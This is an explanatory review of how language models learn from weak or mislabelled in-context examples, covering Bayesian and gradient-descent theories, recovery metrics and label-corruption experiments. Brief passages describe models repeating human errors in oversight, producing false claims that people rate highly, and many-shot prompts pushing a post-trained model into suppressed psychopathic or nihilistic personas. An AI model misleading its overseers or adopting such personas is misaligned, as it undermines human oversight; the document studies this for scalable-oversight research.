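# Steering language models with weak demonstrations: why in-context learning allows it and where it fails

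## What it means to steer a model with weak examples

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions. The model can also adapt its output to examples or instructions in the prompt (the text it receives as input) without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Anyone who can write a few examples can therefore give a model a task, even someone who performs that task worse than the model could. Examples written by such a person are weak demonstrations. The model may use them only to identify the task and then answer as well as it can, or it may also copy the person's mistakes.

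### Learning from a prompt

A short prompt for sorting film reviews shows the mechanism.

> Review: A warm, funny film with a terrific cast. Label: positive
>
> Review: Two hours of my life I will never get back. Label: negative
>
> Review: The script is sharp and the ending earns its tears. Label: positive
>
> Review: The lead actor seems to be reading from a card. Label:

The text breaks off after the last "Label:" and the model continues it by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. "Negative" should get a much higher probability than the alternatives, because a text that has followed one pattern three times will most likely follow it a fourth time. The prompt contains no instruction, so the model has to infer from the three demonstrations which two labels are permitted, what format to use, and that the labels concern the reviewer's opinion.

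In experiments with two possible answers, researchers often read the model's probabilities for each answer instead of having it write an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, subtract the log-probability of the negative answer from that of the positive one. For the reviews, a score above zero would mean "positive", and a higher score would mean the model favours that label more strongly.

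Few-shot prompting in this form goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The paper presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and typically gave it 10 to 100 demonstrations per task. Researchers still use the paper's terms zero-shot, for a prompt with no demonstrations, and few-shot, for a prompt with a handful. The term many-shot, for hundreds of demonstrations or more, came into use as models became able to read longer prompts.

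Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model, changes its weights. A developer collects labelled reviews, usually thousands or more, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch to make the given labels more probable. The change persists in every later use of the model, whereas the effect of a demonstration ends with the prompt that contains it. Fine-tuning also directly trains the model to reproduce the labels it receives, whether they are right or wrong. Labels in a prompt involve no such training, so how the model uses them depends on what it learned earlier.

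### Base and post-trained models

That earlier learning comes in two stages. A base model has had only the first, learning to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents* that such a model continues an instruction as it would any other text. A post-trained model has also been trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason through a problem.

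Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produced the right name, but the base model had no indication that the prompt called for a short answer. A few demonstrations in the prompt could have provided one.

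Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. Developers then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and train the model to give the kind people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many recent models are then trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and learn to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A model trained this way can often do a task from a one-line instruction, while a base model depends far more on demonstrations. Results from one kind of model therefore may not apply to the other.

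### How an example can be weak

Weakness is relative to the model being prompted. Labels from a mediocre reader of reviews are weak demonstrations for a large model but may be good ones for a tiny model. Weakness is also a property of the source rather than of each example, since a labeller who is right 60% of the time still supplies many correct examples. Two sources with the same accuracy can be weak in very different ways.

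One kind of weak labeller knows the right answer but flips it with a fixed probability, regardless of what the review says. If that probability is 40%, the correct label is still more common for every type of review, and the errors follow no pattern. At 50%, the labels are random and carry no information about which reviews are positive, although the prompt still shows film reviews, a layout and two label words. Above 50%, the labels are a better fit for the reversed task, in which praise counts as negative.

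Another labeller reads everything literally and marks every sarcastic review, such as "Just what the summer needed, a fourth sequel", as positive. If 40% of the reviews are sarcastic, this labeller is also right 60% of the time. But these errors follow a rule that a model can learn. More examples help random errors average out, but they only make a regular error clearer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study of small models supervising large ones, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) regard errors that depend on the item as much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Real weak supervisors, whether small models or people, tend to make such errors because they find some items harder than others.

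When a demonstration's answer is longer than a label, it can be weak in more ways. A worked solution to a maths problem may reach the right number through an invalid step, or use a sound method but make an arithmetic error. An essay may be accurate but badly organised. The model could copy some of the answer's features, such as its length, layout, method, standard of care or final result, but not others, so scoring only the final result would miss part of the demonstration's effect.

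In the last case, the examples are all correct but easier than the target problem. Someone who can solve school arithmetic but not competition problems writes out correct solutions to the arithmetic, then asks the model a competition problem. The hope that supervision on easy tasks will improve performance on harder ones is called easy-to-hard generalization. The weakness of these examples is that they can fit more than one rule. Suppose a prompt contains correctly labelled, plain-spoken reviews and then asks the model to label a sarcastic one. The rules "label by what the reviewer means" and "label by the literal wording" agree on every example but give different labels for the sarcastic review.

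### Elicitation and imitation

Suppose the demonstrations come from the literal-minded labeller and the new review is the one about the fourth sequel. If the model answers "negative", it has inferred from the examples that the task is to sort reviews by opinion, then used its existing ability to recognise sarcasm. This is elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has. A model that answers "positive" is imitating the labeller, including the labeller's error. Both behaviours give the same label on a plain review, so we can tell them apart only on items the labeller gets wrong.

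A model shown weak examples may copy their mistakes or may do the task better than the examples do. A base model is trained only to continue texts in the way they were going, and a document full of naive labels most plausibly continues with another naive label. But a capable model will already represent the difference between praise and mockery, so the examples need only show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues base their hope for weak supervision on this second argument, which is limited by the fact that no example can elicit an ability the model lacks. Lambert discusses a similar view, that post-training mostly extracts what pretraining put into the base model, and expects it to hold only for the lighter kinds of post-training.

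Users sometimes want the model to imitate their examples, even when the labels look odd. A film distributor might have a policy of labelling every lukewarm review "negative", and its examples could be identical to those of an overly harsh labeller. The model cannot tell from the prompt alone whether an odd label is a convention to follow or an error to ignore.

The difference matters most where people have to supervise systems that outperform them. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a standard definition of it from Bowman and colleagues. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge for safety or faithfulness to instructions. Any examples people could provide of how to judge it would be weak.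 If those examples elicit what the model already knows, people can direct it at work they could not do themselves. But a model that imitates the examples gives the verdict a human reviewer would have given, and its errors are hard to notice because they match what the reviewers already believed. Burns and colleagues argue that future models may be especially prone to this, since models trained on human writing are likely to become very good at predicting what a person would say. A milder form of the problem already exists. Canavan and colleagues note that training on human judgements can lead models to repeat human mistakes or to produce false claims that people rate highly.

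### Two measures of success

Researchers measure how well weak supervision has worked by comparing the model's score with two reference points. Both measures below need gold labels, the answers taken as correct in a dataset, so researchers can calculate them only for tasks with known answers, which excludes the tasks that motivate the research.

The first measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues define as

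PGR = (result − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's score with gold labels − weak supervisor's score).

A PGR of 1 means that weak supervision worked as well as gold labels would have, and a PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor. The second measure replaces the supervisor's score with the strong model's own score when it sees no examples:

share of zero-shot gap = (result − zero-shot score) / (score with gold examples − zero-shot score).

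Performance gap recovered (PGR) and the share of the zero-shot gap recovered can differ widely. In an invented example, a weak supervisor labels 60% of the reviews correctly. The strong model gets 72% right zero-shot, 75% with the supervisor's labelled examples in its prompt, and 90% with gold examples. PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5, while the share of the zero-shot gap recovered is (75 − 72) / (90 − 72), or one sixth.

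| What the strong model does | Accuracy | PGR | Share of zero-shot gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the supervisor's answers exactly | 60% | 0 | −2/3 |
| Answers as if the examples were absent | 72% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Answers with the weak examples (the case above) | 75% | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| Answers with gold examples | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The second row explains the discrepancy. A model that ignored the weak examples would already have a PGR of 0.4 because it is better than its supervisor. The examples account for only 0.1 of the 0.5 in the worked case. PGR compares the strong model with its supervisor, while the zero-shot measure shows only what the examples added, so the latter is usually more informative about steering.

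Measuring recovery from the zero-shot score can also overstate how much a model has improved. Suppose a base model scores 50% zero-shot because it has not picked up the format, and 60% with the weak examples, the same as its supervisor. If the gold score is 90%, the model has recovered a quarter of the zero-shot gap, but its PGR is zero. Brown and colleagues warned that a zero-shot test can be unfairly hard when the expected format is unclear, so part of any recovered gap may come only from the examples making the format clear. A useful check is to prompt with randomly labelled examples, which show the format but give no information about the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues include this among their baselines.

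One also can't tell from an accuracy of 75% which answers changed. The weak examples might have raised the score by eight points by making the task clear and lowered it by five through copied errors, for a net gain of three. To detect copied errors, one has to look at the reviews the supervisor mislabels and check whether the model agrees with the supervisor more often with the examples than without them.

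Published percentages are hard to compare because studies choose different reference points. Burns and colleagues define the upper one as a strong model fine-tuned on gold labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, measure prompting methods against the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of many-shot prompting with gold labels, and use a different gap for fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports two zero-shot baselines, one from a base model with a carefully optimised prompt and one from a commercial chat model.

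Even the same baseline can give different results in different studies. On the Gender dataset, which both of these last two studies used, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% and a gold many-shot accuracy of about 78%, while the earlier study found about 65% and 80%. Shrivastava and colleagues were unsure why, but suspected that the prompt format was partly responsible. A method that gained three points over zero-shot would recover the whole gap between zero-shot and gold many-shot accuracy by the later figures, but only a fifth of it by the earlier ones. Raw accuracies are safer to compare, and readers can calculate both measures from them when a study reports all four.

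## Theory: examples as evidence about which task is meant

Much of the theory of in-context learning treats the examples in a prompt as evidence. Several tasks could have produced the same few labelled reviews, and a good text predictor has to weigh those tasks against one another before it can predict the next label. On this Bayesian account, the probability of an answer is an average over the possible tasks:

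P(answer | prompt) = Σₖ P(answer | query, k) × P(k | examples)

The index k runs over the tasks the model learned in pretraining, and the query is the new item. P(k | examples) is the posterior probability of task k given the examples. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(k), the task's prior probability, times P(examples | k), the probability of these examples if k is the task. The remaining factor, P(answer | query, k), is the probability the model assigns to an answer to the query if the task is k.

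Weak examples affect this formula only through the posterior. If they make "sort reviews by opinion" the most probable task, the answer comes from P(answer | query, k), which depends on how well the model reads reviews, not on how accurate the labeller was. A wrong label lowers the probability of the right task, but that task is still the most probable if the examples count more heavily against the alternatives. This describes elicitation in Bayesian terms, but the formula also allows imitation, because "label reviews the way a careless reader would" is a task that a model may have learned from text by careless readers.

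### Inferring a concept from a document

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) derived the account from a simplified picture of pretraining. Every document has a hidden concept, such as "biography", that determines which words tend to follow which. Predicting the next word well requires inferring the concept from the words so far. A few-shot prompt differs from real biographies because it jumps from a nationality to a new person's name. One of their examples states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Each line still fits the biography concept, so a model that infers the concept can supply "Polish".

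Their theorem gives conditions under which this works. It assumes the model fits its pretraining data perfectly and the right concept is among those it learned. For a wrong concept, let r be the average per example of log [P(example | wrong concept) / P(example | right concept)]. After n examples, the odds of the wrong concept relative to the right one have changed by a factor of about eⁿʳ, which shrinks to zero as n grows if r is negative. For r to be negative, the two concepts' predictions must differ enough, summed over all the tokens of an example, to outweigh the error from the unnatural jumps between examples. The model's most probable answer then approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate. Because the sum covers the input as well as the label, a mislabelled review can still be evidence about the task.

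The theorem does not cover weak labels, because it assumes that the right concept generated every example, including its label. Xie and colleagues left prompts that match no learned concept to later work. Somerstep and colleagues address answers written by a weaker model in a refinement theorem.

In a companion experiment, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with their length. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. The examples could therefore identify a concept the network had already learned but could not teach it a new one, at least in a synthetic setting designed to match the theory. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper, cautions that the result is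 not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. It does accept that a trained network can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, based on tests that compare small transformers with exactly calculated posteriors.

### When more examples turn elicitation into imitation

A few weak labels can be strong evidence about which task is meant. In an invented example, a prompt contains eight reviews, six with the right label and two with the wrong one. Under one possible task, noisy truth, each label is right with probability 0.8. Under another, noisy reversal, praise counts as negative and each label is right with probability 0.2. Each right label therefore favours noisy truth by 4 to 1, and each wrong label favours noisy reversal by 4 to 1. The two wrong labels cancel two of the right ones, and the remaining four favour noisy truth by 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1. Eight right labels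 would have given 65,536 to 1, but 256 to 1 is enough for most purposes.

Suppose that both wrong labels belong to sarcastic reviews, and that another task the model could infer is to reproduce the labels of a literal-minded reader whose errors it can predict. This task gives each of the eight observed labels, including the wrong ones, a probability of 0.9. The set then has probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, which is 41 times higher than under noisy truth. The task's prior should be low, because a particular kind of bad labeller is a much more specific guess than "mostly right". With prior odds of 1 to 1,000 against noisy truth, the eight examples raise the odds to 41 to 1,000, a posterior of about 4%. Every further eight examples with the same mix multiply the odds by 41 again.

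| Examples | Posterior of the literal-minded labeller against noisy truth | Probability of the right label on a new sarcastic review | Probability of the right label on a new plain review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 77% | 80% |
| 16 | 63% | 36% | 86% |
| 24 | 99% | 11% | 90% |

The last two columns apply the mixture formula to these two tasks. Noisy truth gives the right label a probability of 0.8 on any review, while the literal-minded labeller gives it 0.9 on a plain review and 0.1 on a sarcastic one. Between 8 and 24 examples, the model shifts from elicitation to imitation, although the quality of the labels stays the same. Its answers on plain reviews improve over the same range, so a test set with few sarcastic reviews could make the extra examples look helpful.

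The switch depends on the errors being predictable. If the two wrong labels had fallen on plain reviews, and the sarcastic reviews had been labelled correctly, the literal-minded labeller hypothesis would have predicted four of the eight labels wrongly. The probability of the set under that hypothesis would have been 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴, and noisy truth would have fitted about 160 times better. More examples with random errors would widen that gap. Predictability also depends on the model, since a small network may be unable to represent a reader who misses sarcasm. Burns and colleagues are concerned that future models will be very good at predicting what people would say. In these terms, the concern is that tasks of the imitating kind will fit human labels more and more closely.

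A low prior delays the switch but does not prevent it. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the two tasks become equally likely after about 15 examples, and at 1 to 1,000,000, after about 30. Making imitation a thousand times less plausible only doubles the number of examples needed, because each example multiplies the odds in its favor. The measurements described below suggest that evidence accumulates more slowly than this in real models.

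### The forward pass as a learning algorithm

Another account explains in-context learning through the forward pass, in which a network computes probabilities for the next token from its prompt. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error on some data. Two groups showed in 2022 that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can take such steps on the examples in its prompt while its own weights stay fixed. The steps adjust a small temporary model that exists only in the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes.

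Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave the simplest construction. Let the examples be pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and let the temporary model predict y = Wx. One gradient step on its average squared error over N examples, with step size η, changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after this step is (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x). Each example contributes its label, weighted by how closely its input matches x. An attention layer without the usual step that turns match scores into proportions can compute exactly this sum. When the group trained one such layer on regression problems, its error matched that of one gradient step, and its learned weights agreed with their construction. They expected the finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in larger networks.

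The same sum also gives the effect of wrong labels. In another invented case, two numbers describe each review, the first for the opinion it expresses and the second for its literal wording, and each is +1 or −1. A plain positive review is (1, 1), a plain negative one is (−1, −1) and a sarcastic negative one is (−1, 1). The match score is 0 between a sarcastic review and a plain one, and 2 between two sarcastic reviews. So if the temporary model starts from zero, six correct labels on plain reviews have no influence on a new sarcastic review, and two wrong labels on sarcastic reviews decide the result, so the model copies the error without inferring who the labeller was.

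Starting from zero leaves out what the network learned in pretraining. Suppose the temporary model instead starts with W = (1, 0), so that it scores reviews by opinion alone. It correctly scores the new sarcastic review at −1. The plain examples produce no error, so they change nothing, but the two mislabelled ones pull the score towards +1 at every step. With η = 0.2, the score crosses zero on the seventh step. Stopping before then would keep the pretrained model's answer, while running to the end would reproduce the labeller's.

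The two accounts agree that random errors would largely average out among similar examples. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers can implement gradient descent and ridge regression, a way of fitting a line that penalises large weights. They then trained transformers on linear problems with noisy labels. The predictions came closest to ridge regression with the penalty set to σ²/τ², where σ² is the noise variance and τ² is the prior variance of the true weights. This penalty is also the optimal Bayesian one, so under either account a network trained on noisier labels gives each label in the prompt less influence.

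The Bayesian account can therefore be read as describing which predictions a model makes, and the learning-algorithm account as describing the steps that produce them. Researchers still disagree about which algorithm it is. Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to ordinary least squares. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. All these networks were trained directly on regression problems, so the results show what transformers can do, but not what a model trained on ordinary text does with film reviews.

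### Recognising a task and learning one

With weak demonstrations, whether the model uses the pairing of inputs and labels matters more than which algorithm it runs. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt but not on how they are paired. For example, the model identifies the task from film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", then applies what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model learns the mapping from the pairs themselves, which is the only option when the mapping is new.

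They separated recognizing a task from learning it by using three kinds of prompt, across 16 classification datasets and three families of models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT). The first kind had gold labels. The second had labels drawn at random from the usual words, so only recognition could help. The third replaced those words with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, assigned afresh for each test item, with no other hint of the task, so the model had to learn the mapping. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and examples were added, but even tiny models beat chance. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, did so by about 10 points after eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly however many examples they saw, while the largest models improved steadily. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with the symbols as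 with gold labels.

Elicitation from weak examples only requires the model to recognize the task. If these trends carry over to weak labels, a handful of examples provides most of the benefit, and further examples mainly give the model more chance to learn the labeller's mapping, including its errors, which larger models are better at learning. However, the experiment covered only classification, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that apparent task learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the prompt to something it already knows.

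The Bayesian formula can accommodate both abilities if some of the tasks k are broad. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that the behaviour of trained networks fits a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors. One covers only the tasks seen in training, and the other covers the whole continuous range from which those tasks were drawn. More diverse training data shifts the weight towards the second predictor, which can fit a mapping that was not in the training data. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

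Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, worked out mathematically how in-context learning shifts from recognition to learning. In their model, pretraining tasks are linear functions in groups, each with its own typical slope and typical inputs. Examples change the probability an ideal predictor assigns to each group, which amounts to recognition, and move the expected slope within a group away from its typical value, which amounts to learning. The first effect dominates when there are few examples, and the second when there are many.

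In an invented example, a group of tasks has a typical slope of 1, with a prior variance of 0.1 around that slope, inputs at 1 and label noise with variance 1. The predictor can identify the group from the inputs alone. But if the labels are uninformative and average zero, the expected slope after n examples is 10 / (10 + n), which falls to 0.5 after 10 examples and 0.1 after 90. Lin and Lee accordingly predicted that examples with biased or random labels help at first and then do harm as their number grows. They observed this pattern in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4, and attributed earlier failures to notice it to the small numbers of examples tested. In this model, even unpredictable errors can cause the decline, because the prior's influence fades as examples accumulate. Random errors did no lasting harm in the earlier worked case, where the noise rate was fixed. The results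 differ because the two models allow different sets of possible tasks.

### Checking whether models update like Bayesians

The mixture formula has a consequence that researchers can test without knowing a model's tasks or priors. If the examples are independent draws from one task, their order carries no information, so reordering them should not change the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence. Sequences with this property are called exchangeable, and a theorem by de Finetti shows that they always have the mixture form. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that the theorem applies to a transformer only if the transformer treats its examples as exchangeable. Real models often violate this condition. Even in the synthetic experiments by Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

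Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, the martingale property:

P(next item = z | examples) = P(item k places later = z | examples)

Suppose we give a model the results of 50 coin flips and ask for the probability of heads. We could ask immediately, or after the model generates 25 more flips. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the answer should be the same on average. If the average changes, the model has treated its own output as evidence about the coin.

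The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated by the model, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor; GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more frequent with 100 generated flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on a simple text task about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They suggested that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the larger GPT-3.

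These results rule out exact Bayesian inference, but steering with weak examples only requires the examples to raise the probability of the right task by roughly the right amount. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept the negative finding and measure how much the deviations worsen predictions. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 random binary symbols and compared the predicted probabilities for the next symbol with the ideal Bayesian ones, after mixing in 1% of uniform guessing. The 7B model was worse than the ideal by 0.020 bits per prediction and the 14B model by 0.011, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ideal than to simple frequency counts, most clearly when there were few examples. The approximation is therefore good for plain sequences of symbols, but neither study tested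 the different problem of choosing among tasks such as "truth" and "this labeller's view".

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, came closer to it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, in its post-trained version, up to 128 examples of someone answering yes or no to questions such as whether they would do whatever it takes to get what they want. The answers matched a persona that post-training suppresses, for instance a psychopathic or a nihilistic one. The probability that the model would answer in character stayed low at first, rose steeply, and then levelled off. The researchers described the curve with an equation for the log odds of the persona:

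log odds = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ + a·m

The constant b stands for the prior, and N is the number of examples. The last term covers activation steering, in which the researchers added a vector of strength m to the network's activations to push the model towards the persona. They fitted the constants a, b, γ and α to the data. The equation predicted the model's probabilities at held-out steering strengths with an average correlation of 0.98, and the number of examples at which the persona took over with a correlation of 0.97. They found a similar pattern on a sentiment task with permuted labels.

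In the invented table above, α would be zero, because every example there adds the same amount to the log odds. A positive α means that each new example counts for less than the last, which would postpone a switch to imitation. With α at 0.5, doubling the initial unfavourable log odds would quadruple the number of examples needed, instead of doubling it. The result shows that enough examples can make a post-trained model imitate behaviour it would not show by default. But every example in the persona prompts fitted the persona, so the experiment did not test a mix of right and wrong labels. The good fit supports the idea that examples and priors add in log odds, as Bayes' rule requires. It is weaker evidence that the network represents tasks and weighs them, because four fitted constants can describe many S-shaped curves and the fit was to averages over prompts.

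Researchers have also looked for such weighing inside the network. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had the same model read short stories and, after each sentence, rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. A linear formula could predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read only the story, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings moved along smooth paths in a low-dimensional space, where related emotions lay close together. Pushing the activations towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger, and such side effects tended to be larger between emotions closer together in the space.

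The hypotheses in the Bayesian formula may therefore be related rather than separate. If tasks lie in a similar space, evidence for one would also raise the probability of its neighbours. Examples from a labeller who misses sarcasm might then make other kinds of literal reading more likely. This is speculative, because the study looked at emotions and genres in stories, used concepts the researchers chose by hand, and found less structure in a less coherent set of concepts.

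### Predictions that separate the accounts

Both accounts allow a model to ignore random errors and copy regular ones, so neither behaviour distinguishes them. The order of the examples is more informative. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, and so does exact Bayesian inference over independent examples. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) reports that, with eight news examples in ten different orders, LLaMA 7B's sensitivity to order differed from that of gradient descent. This counts against the strict version of each account. Approximate Bayesian inference is still compatible with the result, and an algorithm that processes the examples one at a time may be too, since its output would depend on their order.

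If the learning algorithm starts its temporary model from zero, random labels provide no usable signal, and the model should perform at chance. A Bayesian model can still recognise the task from the inputs and the label words, which fits the above-chance accuracy that Pan and colleagues found with random labels. A learning algorithm can match that accuracy only if it starts with knowledge from pretraining. Something in the prompt must then select the right starting knowledge, and in the Bayesian account the posterior does this.

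For weak demonstrations, the most useful prediction is about errors that don't appear in the examples. Suppose the prompt contains the literal-minded labeller's mistakes on sarcastic reviews, and the new review calls a film "not exactly a failure". If the model has inferred what kind of reader wrote the labels, it should label this review "negative", because such a reader would probably misread the double negative too. If the model has only adjusted its predictions by similarity to the examples, the error should carry over only to the extent that the network represents sarcasm and double negatives similarly. Testing this would therefore require measuring that similarity inside the network as well as counting wrong answers.

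## Experiments that corrupt the labels of the examples

Researchers can test whether a model only recognises the task or also learns from how the examples pair inputs with labels by replacing the labels in the prompt with wrong ones. Most of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models much weaker than today's best. Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms some of the findings and revises others.

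### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared prompts with no examples, prompts with 16 gold-labelled examples, and prompts with 16 examples whose labels they drew at random from the permitted ones. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3. They ran each model with two methods and counted the combinations as twelve models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input text most probable.

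Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, much less than the gain from having examples. Some models kept most of that gain even when every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the gain on multiple choice. Its classification score fell by nearly 10%, but was still better than with no examples.

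The group then changed other parts of the examples. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but by at most 2 under the channel method, in which the model never has to produce a label. When the prompt listed only inputs or only labels, the model did about as well as with no examples, or worse. For the film reviews, this would mean that the model needs to see reviews, the words "positive" and "negative", and the layout that pairs them, but hardly needs the right word after each review.

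Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned to connect praise with "positive" in pretraining, and that the examples helped them identify the task. On this account, the examples elicit what the models already know and teach them almost nothing new. If this were true in every case, a poor labeller's examples would be nearly as useful as an expert's.

Their own results give reasons for doubt. Under the direct method, several models did no better than guessing on many datasets even with gold labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. The averages also hid large differences between datasets. For example, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on sentences from financial news when random labels replaced the gold ones.

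### Sensitivity hidden by averages

A reply the same year, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), measured these differences on 17 classification datasets. For each one, it fitted a straight line to the model's accuracy as the share of correct labels in the prompt varied:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (share of correct labels)

The slope β₁, which measures sensitivity to the labels, averaged 0.309 under the direct method, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. Labels from someone who is right 60% of the time would therefore lower accuracy by about 12 points compared with correct labels. The slope reached 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where the same error rate would lower accuracy by about 33 points, and was slightly negative on some others. Where it was below 0.1, the models generally performed poorly even with correct labels. Including such tasks in the average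 understates how much labels matter on tasks the models can do.

Some of the sensitivity comes from changes in how often each label appears in the prompt. Most posts in a hate speech dataset may be harmless, for example, so corrupting the labels also changes their frequencies, and models tend to favour labels they see often. With balanced examples, the average slope on the imbalanced datasets was lower, but still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, and 0.308 for GPT-J, so the pairing of inputs and labels also matters. A more detailed description of the task made the models less sensitive to wrong labels without lowering accuracy. Writing one is an easy precaution for anyone who has to use weak examples.

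Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when a different label becomes the most probable one. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities instead, for every number of examples that fitted in the prompt. On all nine of their tasks, Llama 2 70B gave the right answer a lower average log-probability with random labels than with gold labels. The difference was 0.51 (natural log) on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, so the right label typically received about 60% of the probability it had received with gold labels. A fall from 95% to 57%, for example, would not change the accuracy.

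Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the earlier study found so little effect. It did not measure probabilities, and performance on some of its tasks may have been close to guessing. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affect larger models more. It also mostly used 16 examples, and random labels do more harm as the number of examples grows, which fits Lin and Lee's prediction about uninformative labels. For some small models, random labels even improved the probabilities, presumably because the examples still showed which task to do. Canavan and colleagues still use randomly labelled prompts as a baseline in 2026 for the same reason.

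To rule out pretraining as the source of the answers, a further test used private messages between two of the researchers and asked models to identify the writer from labelled examples. All but one of the models did better than guessing, though none could have learned these two people's styles from public text. Pan and colleagues would call this task learning, since the mapping can only have come from the examples.

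### Flipped labels

Unlike random labels, flipped labels carry as much information as correct ones, but for the opposite mapping. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the labels keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows them perfectly would fall from 90% to 10% when every label is flipped. Accuracy well below 50% therefore suggests that the model is following the examples.

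The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% when the examples had correct labels to 22.5% when every label was flipped. Reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%, so the drop was about 84% of what a complete reversal would have caused. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Small models stayed roughly level and seldom dropped below chance, even when every label was wrong. The GPT-3 models fell only to chance.

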